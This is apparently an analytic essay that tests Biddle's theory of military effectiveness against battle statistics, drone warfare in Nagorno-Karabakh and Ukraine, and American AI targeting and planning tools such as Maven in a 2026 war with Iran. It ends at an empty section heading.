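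A record of who won also leaves out the winner's losses. When China invaded Vietnam in 1979, it won the battle at Lang Son but lost so many troops that it chose not to go on to Hanoi. A table of victories would still count that battle in favor of whatever methods the Chinese used.

A similar test supports the importance of technology. *Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020) records which side, if either, controlled the air in the decisive battle of each conventional war from 1932 to 2003. Air superiority made a country significantly more likely to win both the battle and the war, and it predicted the winner of the war better than other well-known factors. Countries that gain control of the air also tend to have trained pilots and good organization, so the finding does not isolate the effect of the aircraft themselves. The result is also compatible with Biddle's theory, as the simulations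 of 73 Easting without air supremacy showed.

### Wealth and skill

Michael Beckley's *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010) is the most important challenge to this line of research. Using the same corrected battle data, Beckley found that economic development predicted a country's military effectiveness better than democracy, culture or human capital did. If he is right, researchers who credited those traits were mostly observing that rich countries fight better than poor ones.

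Wealth could produce that pattern in two ways. A rich country can buy better tanks and aircraft, which would make wealth an alternative explanation to skill. It can also educate its recruits and pay for the fuel and ammunition they use in training. In that case, wealth makes soldiers more skilled, and Biddle's account of the battle itself still holds.

The effects of income and skill are hard to separate statistically because income is much easier to measure. Suppose skill alone decided every battle, and rich countries usually had more skillful armies. A researcher with accurate income figures but only a rough measure of skill would still find that income predicted victory after controlling for skill, since income would reflect differences in skill that the rough measure missed. Researchers can make the reverse mistake and credit skill for the effects of better weapons, because they often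 measure troop quality by military spending per soldier, which also pays for weapons.

Cases in which wealth and skill diverge are more informative. Hezbollah was far poorer than Israel and used cover better than the armies of several richer Arab states. South Vietnam had lavish American support and fought less effectively than the North. Talmadge studies states that have the money, people and technology for a good army and still fail to build one. Hezbollah and North Vietnam both received weapons and training from foreign patrons, so they do not show that a skilled army can do without resources. The cases together suggest that wealth makes skill easier to acquire, that rulers can waste the opportunity, and that a poor but determined organization can sometimes acquire skill with outside help. It remains unknown how much of Beckley's result comes from better training and how much from better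 equipment.

Other statistical work also suggests that numbers and resources matter. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability across interstate wars and found that all three contributed to victory, with capability the strongest and most consistent predictor. This conflicts with Biddle's report that standard measures of capability predict victory no better than a coin flip. Some of the disagreement may come from what each measure includes, since an index that counts military spending also partly reflects training. The study also found that democracies' apparent advantage depended on whether Israel was classed as Western.

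### How well the evidence supports the theory

The studies by Biddle, Biddle and Long, and Beckley share battle data, so an error in that data would affect all three, and their findings do not independently confirm one another. The database gives no sources for its figures, so other researchers cannot retrace how its compilers arrived at them. It contains only one battle from the Vietnam War, and the information on that battle is incomplete.

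In a broader set of wars from 1816 to 1990, armies with better troops and more material had better loss ratios, but democracies had no reliable advantage. The link between troop quality and casualties has therefore held up outside the original data better than the link between democracy and casualties, though spending per soldier may not measure troop quality.

The skill-technology interaction has much less statistical support than the general idea that skill matters. Testing it properly would take a large set of battles with independent records of both armies' weapons and methods. Grauer and Horowitz's coding is a step toward that, but the best evidence for the interaction comes from individual battles and simulations. According to the Dupuy Institute, Biddle himself called the record of predictions based on force employment "poor", though he thought no rival approach had proved itself either.

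Most of these datasets also leave out wars against armed groups, so they don't include the Lebanon campaign. The battle records stop by 1990 and the air-superiority data stop in 2003, before cheap drones let small units see the battlefield from above.

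## Drones in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, 2020–2026

The modern system works because soldiers can hide, and drones make hiding much harder. A drone can watch a field for hours and direct artillery at whatever moves, or fly into the target itself. Azerbaijan used large, expensive drones to help defeat Armenia in 2020. Russia and Ukraine, at war on a far larger scale since 2022, have come to rely on small, cheap ones.

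### Azerbaijan's victory in 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan that Armenian forces had controlled since a war in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on September 27, 2020 and won in 44 days. Its drones included the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which drops small guided bombs, and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. Early in the war, Azerbaijan's drones destroyed about 60 Armenian air defense systems. Many commentators concluded that drones had decided the war and that the tank was finished.

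Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) disputed this in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They studied large drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms and can fly for many hours, in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They found little support for the expectation, among believers in a drone revolution, that such aircraft would slip past air defenses, help weak armies against strong ones or make close combat unnecessary. Air defenses in Libya and Syria had shot down some of the same models that worked well for Azerbaijan, so the aircraft alone could not explain Azerbaijan's success.

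To get through the Armenian defenses, Azerbaijan had converted old An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control, and it sent them ahead as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they revealed their positions, and Azerbaijan destroyed the radars with loitering munitions and missiles that home in on radar signals. It jammed other radars with Turkish equipment. Later in the war, Armenia brought in newer missiles and Russian jammers, and the drones became less effective, but these systems were too few and came too late.

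Armenian troops also made themselves easy to find by moving in large groups, in the open and in daylight. They kept doing so for days after the danger was clear. Armenia lost about a third of its tanks. In Syria earlier that year, Turkish forces had located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones. When the Syrians switched from phones to paper messages, Turkey quickly lost much of its advantage.

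Infantry fought the most important battle in Nagorno-Karabakh at close range. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach the hilltop city of Shusha, which about 2,000 Armenian troops held. Fog kept Azerbaijan's drones from attacking Armenian armor, so the special forces fought in the streets with rockets, antitank missiles and artillery support. Armenia conceded defeat soon after the city fell.

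The case supports Biddle, but it does not separate skill from equipment very well. Many of Armenia's air defense systems dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not track small aircraft. Azerbaijan spent more than three times as much on defense, and Turkey supplied drones, jammers and trained crews. Calcara and colleagues acknowledge that the modern system depends much more on technology in the air than on land. Better-hidden Armenian tanks would have survived longer, but even a highly skilled crew could not have shot down a drone that its radar could not detect. The study also leaves out the small drones that soon mattered most in Ukraine.

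### Biddle's case on Ukraine

Biddle applied his theory to Ukraine in "Back in the Trenches", an essay for *Foreign Affairs* in the autumn of 2023. He summarized it in *Military Times* and, that October, in CFR's *Academic Webinar* (2023). He argued that the results were mostly familiar, even though the tools were often new. He compared each army's tank losses with the number of tanks it had at the start of the period.

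| Army | Period | Tanks lost, as a share of those held at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Battle of Amiens, four days in 1918 | 98% |
| Germany | 1943 | 113% |
| Germany | 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union | 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union | 1944 | 80% |
| Russia | First 12 months in Ukraine | About 50% to 96%, depending on the estimate |
| Ukraine | First 12 months | More than 50% |

Biddle saw no reason to conclude from tank losses in Ukraine that the tank was obsolete, because losses had been similar in 1918 and 1943 and few people drew that conclusion then.

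One objection to the Amiens figure is that most of those tanks had broken down or got stuck, and records in *Tanks in the ‘Hundred Days’ 1918* (Blaber 2015) support it. Of 687 British tanks that went into action, the enemy knocked out 193, or 28 percent. The Tank Corps handed over 480 for salvage, so at least 287 of these, about 60 percent, had probably failed for other reasons. A British report written during the battle put the endurance of a heavy tank at three days. The Amiens figure therefore reflects the reliability of engines and tracks in 1918 more than how deadly the battlefield was.

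The figures from the Second World War do not depend on Amiens, but they can also mislead. Germany lost 113 percent of the tanks it had in January, which was possible only because it acquired more during the year. Its losses were therefore a smaller share of all the tanks it had available. Biddle's narrower point holds, since an army can lose a great many tanks and still have good reason to use them.

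Biddle's second comparison concerns artillery, which had caused more casualties than any other weapon in earlier wars. He assumed it caused 85 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine and took the casualty total from the Ukrainian Defense Ministry. This gave about eight casualties per hundred shells, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw a nearly steady rise over a century, with no sudden jump when drones began to find targets.

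Three averages cannot show much about when the rise happened, because nearly eighty years separate the last two. Soldiers had also spread out much more since 1918, so a rate four times that of the First World War may understate how much more dangerous it had become to be seen.

Biddle's third argument is that attacks in Ukraine succeeded where the defense was shallow and lacked reserves, and failed where it was deep. In 2022 Russia captured more than 42,000 square miles in its opening offensive, and Ukraine retook more than 19,000 around Kyiv and 2,300 near Kharkiv. Yet Russia needed ten months and suffered perhaps 60,000 to 100,000 casualties to take Bakhmut, and the Ukrainian counteroffensive of summer 2023 did not break through. Biddle pointed out that both armies had used drones heavily from the beginning, in the successful attacks as well as the failed ones.

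The equipment changed more than this suggests. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* puts Ukraine's production capacity at about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 and a projected 7 million in 2026. The big advances all came in the first year, when small drones were scarcer than they later became. But the 2023 counteroffensive favors Biddle's explanation, because minefields and a deep defense stopped it without millions of drones, before Ukraine greatly expanded drone production in 2024.

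Finally, Biddle described how quickly each side adapted. The TB2 destroyed exposed Russian columns in the first weeks. The columns then hid more carefully, and Russian air defenses shot down so many TB2s that Ukraine stopped flying them. Both armies turned to drones too cheap to be worth an antiaircraft missile, and jamming became the main defense against them. He also warned that videos mislead the public, because nobody posts footage of a drone that missed or found nothing.

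One of his examples is now out of date. A guided artillery shell cost about $100,000, so an army could not afford to fire one at every two-soldier foxhole, even if it knew where they all were. Dispersion therefore protected soldiers by making each one a poor target for an expensive weapon. It protects them much less against small drones, which an army can afford to use against one person.

### The kill zone

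After its counteroffensive failed, Ukraine was short of infantry and could not count on American supplies, so it expanded its force of drones, which it could make itself. Watling (2025), a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense institute in London, visited Ukrainian units and command posts and describes the result in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. By August 2025 Ukraine could systematically attack Russian forces across a belt about 30 kilometers deep. First-person view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using a live video feed, did much of the killing.

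Estimates of the zone's depth vary with what the observer counts. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimated in June 2026 that movement was dangerous within 15 to 25 kilometers of the front line. It added in *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* that neither army had been able to mass troops or heavy equipment within 30 kilometers. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre 2026) describes a band 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometers) wide where most casualties occur. By comparison, the prepared German defenses at Goodwood were about 12 kilometers deep.

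The danger varies across the zone. Watling reports that most FPV kills took place within 3 kilometers of Ukraine's forward positions, on either side. Farther back, the main risk is to vehicles bringing supplies or fresh troops. In early 2026, Russia fitted drones with Starlink satellite terminals, which let its pilots threaten Ukrainian supply lines at greater distances, according to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

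Drones' share of the damage in Ukraine depends on whether one counts people or vehicles. In ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, Rob Lee, an analyst who has spent long periods near the front, discusses why drones cause about 80 percent of casualties. An article in the US Army War College's War Room (2025) repeats a report that first-person-view (FPV) drones accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of destroyed vehicles, and that mines or missiles had usually stopped an armored vehicle before a drone hit it. Both figures can be right, since a soldier on foot is much easier to kill than a tank. Manufacturers have an interest in the higher numbers, and the founder of one Ukrainian drone company has credited drones with 90 percent of confirmed Russian losses in 2025.

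Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as Ukraine publicly claimed, because Russian crews recovered and repaired many that were hit. But even a cautious estimate of drones' share of casualties undermines Biddle's artillery comparison. If drones rather than shells now cause most casualties, casualties per hundred shells no longer measure how lethal the battlefield is.

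Tank losses have also become hard to interpret because a low loss rate does not show that tanks are safe if commanders have mostly stopped sending them forward. Ukrainian surveillance detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Between August 1 and 24, 2025, it detected 23 within 70 kilometers of the entire front. Russia later used more tanks again, but only for planned attacks. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Russia lost 1,813 tanks in 2025, or about 150 a month, which is hard to reconcile with the August count unless most of the losses came in other months.

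### Fiber-optic cables and automatic guidance

Jamming breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both armies have responded with drones that unspool a thin fiber-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. These drones still have most of the other weaknesses of FPVs. Their payloads are small, bad weather grounds them, and the pilot has to stay in one place while flying them. The enemy can find and kill the pilot, and such attacks have pushed pilots back from the front, so their drones cannot strike as far beyond it.

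Another way around jamming is to let software finish the attack. In "pixel lock", the pilot selects a target on the screen and the drone steers itself toward that part of the image during the final approach. The Ukrainian operators Watling interviewed were unimpressed. One experienced officer said his pilots would never use it if they could keep their video feed, because it made them much less effective against most targets. It did help against objects with regular outlines, such as air defense systems, antennas and other drones.

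Drones that navigate to a fixed target without a pilot had also disappointed. They were easy to intercept and often carried too little explosive, although firing many of them helped to locate enemy air defenses and use up their interceptors. This evidence is from the summer of 2025 and covers fairly simple automation, so it has little bearing on later software or forecasts of AI-directed swarms. It does show that good pilots may avoid a feature even when it works well enough to sell.

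### Attacks by two to five soldiers

Russia adapted to the kill zone by attacking in groups of two to five soldiers, who walk toward the Ukrainian lines under sheets that hide their body heat from thermal cameras. Each carries a radio and several days of supplies. A command post follows them with a drone and tells them where to go. They hide near or behind Ukrainian positions and disrupt resupply. They also draw out Ukrainian drones to search for them, which helps Russian forces find the drones' pilots. When bad weather grounds the drones, more soldiers rush forward on motorcycles, buggies and sometimes armored vehicles, and try to dig in before the weather clears.

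This method gained some ground, but slowly and with heavy casualties. Re: Russia estimates that in 2025 Russia took 4,000 to 5,000 square kilometers, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, and had more than 400,000 soldiers killed or wounded, or roughly 100 casualties per square kilometer. In April 2026, the rate was about 250, based on figures in the Kyiv Independent.

By the autumn, the advance had nearly stopped. October was the second month in a row in which Russia lost more ground than it took, according to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026). *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites an ISW estimate that Russian troops took or consolidated 197 square kilometers that month but gained just under 20 after losses elsewhere. Ukraine put Russian casualties in November at 68,104. It has reason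 to overstate such numbers, but the trend is fairly clear.

Analysts disagree about whether Russia gained any ground. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) reports that the last week of November brought Russia's sixth weekly net loss of ground in a row. It is often unclear who holds a field when a few soldiers from each side are hiding among the other's positions. By any of the analysts' counts, the change was tiny compared with the German advance of March 1918.

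### The modern system taken further, or its failure

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, thinks the war in Ukraine meets the definition of a revolution in military affairs. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), he points to large numbers of cheap precision weapons, the growing difficulty of maneuver, and rapid adaptation as a military skill in its own right. Michael Horowitz, an early critic of *Military Power*, says in CFR's *Autonomous Ukraine* that drones in such numbers are fundamentally changing how countries fight.

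Others think drones look so powerful because the armies using them maneuver badly. *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (Salinas and LeVay, 2026) borrows a historian's remark that the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that cheap drones have been so effective in Ukraine because neither side controls the air and both lost their best armored units early in the war.

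Both readings can be checked against the separate parts of the modern system, and they do not all give the same answer.

Cover and concealment still work, though they take far more effort. Ukrainian infantry dig roofed positions for two or three people under trees. Artillery crews keep each gun in a covered pit, seldom fire more than ten rounds at a time and normally hold their fire if a drone is watching. Watling finds that guns used this way can survive very well. Surprise is also still possible. HKS Student Policy Review's *U.S. National Security Policymakers Are Learning (Some Of) The Wrong Lessons* notes that Ukraine achieved almost complete surprise when it invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Drones have therefore not met Biddle's condition for the end of the modern system, which was that hiding no longer helps.

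However, they have come closer to it than he allowed in 2023, when he argued that concealment kept a large share of targets invisible most of the time. Watling observed that Ukrainian pilots could see far more targets than they could hit. Some soldiers in the kill zone therefore survive because the enemy lacks enough effective drones, and they could lose some of that protection even if they hide just as well.

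Dispersion poses the greatest problem for the theory, because soldiers may now have to spread out too far for combined arms to work. Three people under a thermal sheet can survive, but they cannot clear a minefield or suppress defenders while others cross a field. Larger attacks tend to break down on the way to the front, because precision weapons can destroy the mine-clearing vehicles and leave the tanks and infantry behind them stuck.

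Drones have hampered concentration even more. Sensors now reveal much of an attacker's buildup, and Ukrainian units routinely drop mines along the expected route while the Russians are still assembling. Drone pilots and gunners in neighboring sectors can also strike the attackers without moving, so the defender can mass its fire about as fast as the attacker masses its troops. If the attackers break through, drones strike their supply trucks, which slows them before they can exploit the gap. According to ISW, neither side has carried out large-scale maneuver since late 2023.

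On this point, the evidence so far favors those who believe in a revolution. Under Biddle's theory, a thin defense without enough reserves should break. Ukraine's line has been dangerously short of infantry, yet Russia has not broken through it despite having more recruits. Drones seem to have partly substituted for the depth and reserves that the theory requires.

Biddle's defenders can answer that Russia attacks badly. Watling describes an army that barely trains its infantry, cares little whether they live and fails to use the openings it creates. On this view, a skilled attacker might have broken the Ukrainian line despite the drones. But the same explanation would fit almost any failed Russian attack. No well-trained army with control of the air has tried to cross a zone covered by drones, so nobody can yet say how much of the stalemate comes from drones and how much from the condition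 of the two armies.

A few Ukrainian units provide the best evidence that combined arms can recover. They divide the capture of a small sector into about seven steps over five to ten days. They locate the enemy's guns, jammers and drone pilots, then destroy them or cut them off with mines and drones. Next they wear down the defenders' positions and keep FPV drones overhead so that nobody can move between them. Artillery, jammers and machine guns on robot vehicles then suppress the defenders while infantry arrives in armored vehicles with a few tanks. Fresh troops dig new positions and hold the ground.

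Tanks are useful again in these attacks. With added armor, a tank can take 10 to 15 hits from FPV drones and still be repairable, and it draws fire that would otherwise kill infantry. If possible, the attackers start the assault in bad weather or at dawn or dusk, when thermal cameras work worst. Unguided artillery becomes more valuable once the assault begins, because the attackers' jamming also interferes with their own drones.

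Ukrainian officers estimate that attackers lose 5 to 10 percent of their force in successful attacks of this kind, compared with up to 50 percent in failed attacks without these methods. The comparison is weak because it sets successes against failures, which would make almost any method look good, and because the numbers come from two commanders who developed the tactics. The attacks are also small, since one attacking company may need a battalion of support. They show that skilled troops can still take a position in the kill zone, but not that those troops can break through and keep advancing.

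As Biddle predicted in 2023, armies have needed more depth and more concealment, and jammers and antidrone guns have joined the combined-arms team. In a Ukrainian infantry section of seven, each team of three now has one soldier watching the sky during an assault. Robot vehicles carry supplies and wounded soldiers across ground where people would die. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) quotes Ukraine's defense minister as saying that the country's ground robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026.

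Skill in using the new weapons has mattered too. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, wrote that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each side quickly copies the other's. In Biddle's terms, drones are closer to systemic technology than to one side's lead. Yet the results shifted in 2026. RUSI's *Russia Is Showing Signs of Weakness in Ukraine. So It Hits Harder* (2026) quotes Watling's judgment that Russian combat performance was waning even though Russia's drone strikes and shelling continued at the same rate. Rob Lee told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine had pulled ahead in some uses of small drones and had learned to counter infiltration. Two armies with similar weapons did better or worse as their methods changed, which is what the theory predicts.

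The role of junior leaders may be changing in a way that Biddle did not foresee. Someone at a screen several kilometers away can now make some decisions that sergeants once had to make on the spot, such as where to take cover. A Russian command post can watch a few barely trained soldiers from above and guide them to a hiding place by radio. Ukrainian company headquarters also watch their infantry by drone and coordinate its movements. The soldiers still have to cross the ground and fight when they arrive, and poorly trained ones die in great numbers doing it.

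## AI in American targeting and planning, from Project Maven to the 2026 war with Iran

In Ukraine, officers who guide infantry from a screen still do most of the thinking themselves. The American military has begun to give some of that work to software, which finds targets, suggests weapons to use against them and drafts plans. If skill in using forces decides battles, software that supplies some of that skill should matter more than another missile.

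Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech and former naval intelligence officer, have made the most developed case for doubting that such software makes people less important. Their 2022 paper, *Prediction and Judgment*, argues that AI will make the human element in war more important.

### One targeting decision in four parts

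One way to analyze a decision is to divide it into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, while judgment means deciding which outcomes matter and what to do about them.

Suppose a satellite photographs a truck that may be a missile launcher. The data are the photograph, recent drone video, intercepted radio calls and a database of what the nearby buildings are used for. Prediction turns these into an estimate, say a 90 percent probability that the truck is a launcher. Judgment means deciding how valuable it is to destroy a launcher and how bad it would be to hit an ordinary truck or the people nearby. The action is the strike, and its results become new data.

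Let p be the probability that the truck is a launcher, B the benefit of destroying a launcher, and C the harm of hitting an ordinary truck by mistake. Leaving bystanders aside, the strike is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C. B must therefore be more than two-thirds of C if p is 60 percent, but only more than one-ninth of C if p is 90 percent. Better software can improve the estimate of p, but it can't determine from the photograph how much a mistaken killing should count.

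In this example, a more confident prediction makes the choice easier, because people who disagree about C may still agree to strike at 90 percent. Judgment still becomes more valuable, because when predictions take less effort to make, people have many more trucks to decide about. Economists call such goods complements, as when a fall in the price of bread makes people want more butter.

A commander can also make the judgment in advance by setting a rule, such as striking any launcher identified with 90 percent confidence if no occupied building stands within 300 meters. Software can then apply the rule thousands of times, and whoever wrote the rule has made the judgment for every case. When cases vary too much for a rule, people throughout the organization have to make more judgment calls. AI could therefore centralize some decisions and decentralize others.

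*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020), an earlier version of the argument, sorts military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines can take over, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

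They also expect that if AI becomes good at solving one problem, a clever enemy will change the problem by hiding differently, feeding the system false data or making targets more controversial to strike. Wars fought with AI could therefore drag on without a clear result.

The theory's main limit is that it describes AI as a cheaper way to predict. The 2020 essay attributes the excitement of the time to machine learning, and explicitly not to progress toward AGI. It assumes that machine learning systems do not understand why their predictions matter. The theory gives good reasons to expect people to remain important as long as that assumption is true, but it cannot show that it always will be.

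### The organization behind the software

Lindsay's book *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) explains how systems meant to reduce uncertainty create new kinds of it. Soldiers and analysts spend their time connecting incompatible systems, negotiating access to data, customizing software and working around glitches. During the Iran war, Lindsay argued in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that a digital system's value depends on the organization using it, which can waste advanced technology or make up for weak technology. In his view, the United States could use AI in that war only because of decades of investment and experience.

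This view of software is close to Biddle's view of tanks and aircraft. It implies that an army could buy the same programs as the Americans and get much less from them. The 2020 essay therefore asks whether China's army has the technical skill, flexibility and experience to use its AI in wartime.

The Pentagon's record gives Lindsay some support. A government audit in April 2025 found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its plan for connecting the services' sensors and command systems. In September 2026, *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) said that the Pentagon's staff offices showed no sign that a revolution in automating white-collar work was under way. Yet the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform, has removed some of the friction that Lindsay described.

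### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. For a sense of scale, an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Google worked on Maven at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

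*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the platform that grew out of Project Maven. The platform combines drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the command responsible for the Middle East connected it to 179 data sources. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box, and an analyst checks the label. The system then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack the target, and the operator can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

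Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff had previously moved targets by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Maven, estimated that people had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Stanley said that by September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Much of Maven's gain therefore seems to come from ending clerical work that required little military judgment.

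The best-known measurement comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023–24. Using Maven, about 20 people matched the performance of the targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares an exercise with a war, and sensors and networks had improved over the twenty years in between, but a hundredfold difference is still hard to dismiss. However, it applies to finding and assigning targets, not to planning and running a whole campaign.

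Language models came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to put Claude, Anthropic's language model, on classified networks. Analysts can use such a model to question the data in ordinary language, search thousands of detections for patterns over time, and ask for possible courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from image recognition. Neither figure measures how often the targets were correct.

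In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, this was a dispute between people over who sets limits on the software.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

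The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. They struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to the White House breakdown in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, more than 2,000 of the targets were command and control, about 1,500 were air defenses and about 1,450 were industrial.

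The military used Maven heavily. Its use on classified networks rose 89 percent from one month to the next, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, and its language models processed about 20 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in one day. Stanley was more worried about finding enough computing power than about the enemy.

These numbers do not show how much Maven contributed. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense examples of what its AI tools had produced, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on Maven's performance in the war. The first day is probably the weakest evidence, because planners can prepare an opening target list long before a war. The later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, which Al-Monitor takes from CSIS, is more informative because staff had to keep finding targets and assigning weapons to them,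 but it is unknown how many they could have struck without AI.

The worst known error came on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts 156 dead, including 120 children, while Breaking Defense reports at least 175. Media reports said American officials had confirmed US involvement, and blamed outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and ignored warnings. The building had once been part of a military complex. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

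If the reports are right, the error about the school began in the data. A program can assign high confidence to a wrong match when it relies on an old database entry for a building. People misidentified targets long before AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. AI may have left people less time to catch the mistake about the school. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school as a target, because many people work at once and can approve targets in advance.

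Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from assumptions nobody has challenged. AI that only copies existing procedures would produce the same errors faster. Lewis thought that checking the results afterward mattered more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

An earlier strike shows how a correct detection can still lead to a bad decision. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected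 the vehicle, but the detection left the commander with another life-or-death decision to make in the middle of a raid.

Shabibi also studied Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. According to the article's title, harm increased. But the military keeps the number of strikes that used Maven secret, so the software's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the campaign.

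### Speed without a decision

Nearly nine months after the first strikes, the war had not ended in a clear victory. The opening attack had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son had replaced him. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers would risk sailing through the Strait of Hormuz. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted."

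Cooper's report suggests that targeting speed no longer limited the campaign. American forces could destroy targets faster than their leaders could identify those whose loss would make Iran give in. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

The war fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast of long, controversial conflicts with ambiguous results, but that does not show that AI made it longer or less decisive. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea and Vietnam, and bombing might have failed to produce a political settlement in Iran whatever software the planners used. The war is also a poor test of Biddle's theory, which concerns land battles. But it is good evidence that a large gain in targeting speed does not necessarily bring a similar gain in what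 a war achieves.

### Machine plans against human plans

In a war, only one plan is carried out, so nobody can tell whether AI planned better than people would have. The US Air Force has tried to compare the two directly in trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

In the second trial, in 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built tools for choosing the best available weapon to destroy a given target. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that after only two weeks of development, the tools answered in less than ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

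According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a general told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable." These times appear to be the source of the claim in Breaking Defense (2025) that AI planned about 400 times faster, since ten plans in eight seconds is 400 times the rate of three in 16 minutes. That figure leaves out the time people need to check the plans. If an officer spends a minute on each, ten plans still take about ten minutes to use.

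In the third trial, also in 2025, American, Canadian and British operators worked with seven development teams on the harder task of planning complete courses of action, such as a bomber's route together with the refueling, jamming and reconnaissance it would need. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the machines took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Ninety-seven percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans.

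The Air Force did the grading itself, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Its published comparison is between the best of several machines and typical human performance, which favors the machines. Many of the requirements, such as fuel, timing and distance, are also calculations that a computer should do well. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects. One participant called some of the machine-generated plans "about 80% solutions," good enough to build on.

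Even with these caveats, the gap between 97 and 48 percent is large. In the second trial, the machines were much faster than people but only about as accurate. In the third, the best machine was both faster and better than people, so it is no longer safe to assume that AI sacrifices quality for speed, at least on problems with clear constraints.

The most recent trial brought Air Force and Space Force operators together under rules of engagement that changed as they worked. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no scores for it. The program's director said the experiments were moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to the difficult judgments in Goldfarb and Lindsay's table, and plans for them will be harder to grade because experts may disagree about which is best.

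### A study in which the models were the judges

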